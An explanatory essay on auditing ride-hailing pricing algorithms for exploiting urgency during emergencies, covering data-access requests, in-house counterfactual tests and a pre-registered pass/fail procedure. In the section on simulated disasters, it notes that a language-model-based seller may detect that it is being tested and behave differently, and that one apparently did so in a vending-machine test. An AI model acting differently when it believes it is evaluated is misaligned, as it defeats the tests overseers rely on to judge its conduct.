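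The $38 estimate does not separate the effect of scarcity from the effect of urgency. A formula that divides requests by free drivers would triple a $20 fare if 180 people requested 60 cars. Software that maximises revenue could charge 100 frightened people the same $60 while ten of the 60 cars stood idle, as in the four-evening example, and the estimate would still be $38.

Data on idle cars would separate these two cases. If ten cars are idle when the price is $60, and ten were also idle on a calm evening when it was $20, a shortage of cars can't explain the higher price. If every car is full, the auditor can't tell the cases apart from this data alone, because a crowd can fill the cars whether or not people are frightened. The auditor also needs to know how many people looked for a ride, including those who never requested one.

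### Asking for the records

Customers and drivers can sometimes use the law to get that kind of information. In Britain and the European Union, people have a right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) used this right to audit Uber, working with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers. They pooled the records of 258 British drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

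Each driver's data came in 40 to 45 files, and no trip number linked a passenger's fare to the driver's pay, so the researchers matched them by time. They also lost a year of fares because, from February 2022 to February 2023, the field that had shown what passengers paid contained something else.

That was when Uber introduced a system in London that varies the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately. Binns and colleagues found that Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25 to 29 per cent, and that its share was larger on more expensive trips. In the following year, drivers' average hourly pay, including time spent waiting for work, fell from £22.20 to £19.06 after inflation. The study can't show that the system caused this fall, because passenger demand and the number of drivers also changed. The drivers who volunteered for it may also have had more problems with Uber than other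 drivers did.

These records could help auditors study emergency pricing because they include both passengers' fares and drivers' waiting time. If fares tripled while nearby drivers sat waiting, a shortage of drivers would be a poor explanation. But the records cover only 258 of Uber's 100,000 drivers in Britain, or about one in 400. If 1,000 drivers were near an attack, the sample would probably include only two or three of them. Their records also would not show how many riders had turned down the fare.

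The researchers also trained a model to predict drivers' pay from more than 60 facts about each trip. A model trained on 2021 data explained 84 per cent of the variation in pay in 2022, but one trained on 2022 data did far worse at predicting pay in 2023 than guessing the average. An auditor could similarly train a model on fares from ordinary nights and check whether fares on the night of an attack exceed its predictions. A large error would show that fares no longer followed their usual pattern, but not why.

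Workers can also pool their records without making formal requests. *FairFare* (2025) describes a tool that collected data on 76,625 rides from 45 American drivers. It warns that Uber may use different pricing models in different places at the same time, so an average across cities may not describe any single city.

Access requests can also reveal what a company has inferred about its customers. Kravitz told The Capitol Forum that volunteers used an Oregon law to obtain their profiles from the grocery chain Kroger. The profiles included guesses, many of them wrong, about the volunteers' income and how likely they were to buy a car. A similar request to a ride-hailing company might show whether it stores a score for how urgently someone needs to travel.

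Consumer Reports found that Lyft's patents describe a model that predicts how important a trip is to the rider, and another that scores the rider's willingness to pay more. These models are the closest thing to a deliberate measure of urgency in any public document. But companies patent many things they never use, and Lyft says it does not use behavioural data to set base prices.

In July 2026 Consumer Reports (2026) urged the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Uber and Lyft, and attached a petition with 32,330 signatures. A week later, Mike Lee, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Antitrust, Competition Policy, and Consumer Rights (2026), asked both companies whether a fare can depend on battery level, trip history or the fares a rider has accepted before. He also asked whether they run experiments to estimate how much a rider will pay, and requested the results of any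 tests for discriminatory effects by 14 August.

Lee's letter did not ask about emergencies. Even complete answers to it would not be enough, because a list of inputs does not show how a learned model uses them. A regulator with the power to demand logs should ask for every price the software quoted, including those that riders declined. Each entry would need the time and pickup point, the inputs, the software version, the number of free drivers nearby and whether the rider accepted.

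Uber seems to have much of this already. According to Kravitz, after the Consumer Reports study appeared, Uber identified all 174 volunteers from data that did not include their names, even though the online tests involved no bookings. The company must therefore keep detailed records of people who check a fare without booking. With similar records from the night of an attack, a regulator could compare that night's fares with those on an equally crowded ordinary night.

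Even with the company's records, the regulator may find no comparable ordinary night, and it depends on the company to explain what each field contains, as the missing year in the drivers' data shows.

### Testing the software from the inside

Only a company, or an auditor working inside it, can give its pricing software an invented situation and see what price comes out. There are four useful tests, and each makes up for a weakness in another.

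**Replaying past emergencies.** The tester runs the current software on data recorded during an earlier emergency, such as the London Bridge attack, and notes the prices it would set. This shows whether an old problem would return. The first price in a replay is reliable, but later ones are less so. If the current software charges $22 where the old software charged $42, more people would have requested cars, and the recording doesn't include those requests.

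A tester can change one urgency signal while keeping the drivers, requests and costs the same. For example, with 60 free drivers and 50 requests, the tester gets one price using an ordinary number of recent searches and another using ten times as many. If the price rises from $20 to $60, scarcity can't be the reason, so the algorithm is responding to the searches.

Testing signals only one at a time can miss a response to several together. In the earlier example, the software charged the $60 fare only when at least two of the three weak signals were present. It would pass all three tests of individual signals and still charge $60 when two appeared together, as they often would in a real emergency. The tester should therefore also change the signals in pairs and all at once.

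This test also holds the number of requests fixed, so it misses the part of the urgency effect that comes from fewer riders dropping out at a high fare.

**Comparing price with idle capacity.** The tester uses the company's logs to compare prices during emergencies with prices at other times when the same number of cars were free and the same number of people were looking. The average difference estimates the urgency effect, including the part that works through requests. This method also checks the single-signal test, because it covers signals nobody thought to list. But it relies on past data, so it describes the software that was running then, not a new version.

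**Simulating a disaster.** The tester simulates a city with riders who accept or refuse fares and drivers who may go home, then lets the software set prices while a fire spreads. The tester can run the same fire twice, once with calm riders and once with frightened ones, and keep everything else identical.

Real sales records never show what a shop would have sold in the same week at a different price. *From Forecasting to World Modeling* (2026) explains why, using simulated shop sales. Sales in any week depend partly on a shock to demand that the data do not record. The simulation keeps this shock fixed while it raises or lowers a price by 10 per cent, so it gives the exact effect of the price change. Nobody can rerun a week in a real shop to make the same comparison.

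The answer is exact only for the artificial city. If its designers assume that frightened people will pay twice as much as usual, but real people will pay five times as much, the test will understate the problem. Testers should try a wide range of assumptions, including some that seem extreme. A seller based on a language model may also detect that it is in a simulation and not behave as it would with real customers. One such seller appears to have detected a simulation in a vending-machine test.

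### A procedure with a pass or fail rule

Companies need to decide what counts as passing an audit before they see the results, or they will be tempted to excuse whatever they find. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, propose such an audit for discrimination in insurance and lending. The auditor fixes the design and an acceptable difference in advance, and the result is a pass, a fail or "insufficient information".

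The third outcome exists because failing to find a significant difference does not prove that prices are fair. The sample may be too small to reveal a problem. With a very large sample, though, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Huang and Hooker therefore require positive evidence that the difference is within the acceptable range.

A similar procedure for emergency pricing could have six steps:

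1. List the urgency signals the software could detect, along with other inputs that might stand in for them.
2. Set two limits. For example, the signals may raise prices by no more than 1 per cent on average, and by no more than 10 per cent in any single case.
3. Draw 300 situations at random from the company's logs, then add every recorded emergency as a separate group.
4. Get a price for each situation with the signals absent and with them present, keeping supply, requests and costs the same. Repeat this for each signal, each pair of signals and all of them together.
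5. Fail the software if any single price rises by more than 10 per cent, or if the average increase is clearly above 1 per cent. Pass it only if the average is clearly below 1 per cent and no single price breaks the limit. Otherwise, test more situations before releasing it.
6. Run the software through simulated disasters, with a maximum fare and a minimum share of idle cars that it must put to use, both chosen in advance.

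The tester must define "clearly" with a number, commonly a margin of about 1.65 standard errors on either side of the average. Suppose the tester tries only 50 situations at first and finds an average increase of 0.5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. The standard error is 2.5 / √50, or 0.35, so the plausible range runs from about −0.1 to 1.1 per cent. The result is insufficient information. An ordinary significance test would report no significant effect, which a careless company might treat as a pass.

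With 300 situations and the same average, the range narrows to between about 0.3 and 0.7 per cent, and the software meets the first limit. An ordinary test would now show a statistically significant effect, although it is only 10 cents on a $20 fare.

The limit on single prices matters because a few extreme ones may barely change the average. If the software triples the fare in one situation out of 300 and doesn't change the others, the average rises by only 0.7 per cent. A test of 300 situations can still miss rare violations. If no price in the test breaks the limit, the tester can be about 95 per cent confident that the software would break it in fewer than 1 per cent of such situations.

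Many pricing algorithms always give the same price for the same inputs, so an auditor who wants 300 useful data points needs to test 300 different situations. This also makes the standard formula for the margin of error unreliable in regression, which estimates how a price depends on several factors at once. The formula treats whatever the regression doesn't explain as random noise, but a fixed algorithm has no noise. Huang and Hooker examined prices from 34 car insurers in Illinois for signs that other factors were standing in for race. The standard formula flagged none of the insurers, but with a corrected formula, the evidence was statistically significant for all 34, and 16 exceeded the threshold for a substantial effect.

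The two-fare software from earlier would fail the procedure at the first burst of searches, because its price would jump by 200 per cent. With a cap of $22, its price would never exceed the 10 per cent limit on single prices. But if it charged the extra $2 whenever it detected a burst, it would still fail, because the average increase would be 10 per cent.

A pass would mean that the software does not respond much to the listed signals when supply is fixed. Scarcity could still raise prices steeply in a real emergency, so the last step includes a maximum fare.

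### Rare emergencies and software that keeps learning

Even a large company has little data about any one kind of emergency. Software could have set about 21 multipliers during the London Bridge surge, but they would all have come from the same night, streets and frightened crowd, so for most purposes they count as one observation. Data from thousands of riders would not change that, because a different attack could produce a different pattern for all of them.

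Combining emergencies from different cities helps a little, but a flood that closes roads for days has little in common with a shooting that lasts eight minutes. Kyiv is an exception because its frequent air-raid alerts let auditors compare many similar events in one city. Elsewhere, auditors can study smaller disruptions, such as a metro breakdown, when people also need to travel and have lost their usual alternative, though this method probably underestimates the effect of fear.

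Software that keeps learning creates another problem for auditors, because the version that passed a test in March may not be the one setting prices in June. *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (2026) describes a pilot in which a company retrained its upgrade-pricing software every week. With more data, the software distinguished more precisely between groups of customers, raising prices for those likely to buy anyway and lowering them for price-sensitive groups. Revenue yield rose 16.4 per cent, while the share of customers who bought an upgrade fell slightly.

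The pilot did not involve emergencies, but it shows why auditors should not rely on average prices. The software recommended more decreases than increases, and its designers had limited how often it could do either. An auditor who checked only the average recommendation could have missed the increases for customers who were least likely to refuse.

Two copies of the same learning software can also end up with different prices, because what each copy learns depends on which prices it happens to try. Chica and colleagues showed this for competing Q-learning sellers. One trained copy may pass an audit that another would fail, so a company that retrains its software from scratch needs to test the new copy even if the code hasn't changed.

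A sensible rule is to repeat the test before every release and after every retraining, and to keep some test situations secret from the engineers so that they can't tune the software to pass. Software retrained weekly would then need a weekly test, which a computer can run automatically.

Software that updates after every quote can change too quickly even for that. In the earlier two-fare example, the software could learn to charge $60 within minutes in a busy district, so it could pass a test in the morning and fail the same test by the time people were leaving the scene of an attack. The company would have to stop the software from learning during sudden jumps in demand, or enforce a maximum fare through separate code that the learning system cannot change.
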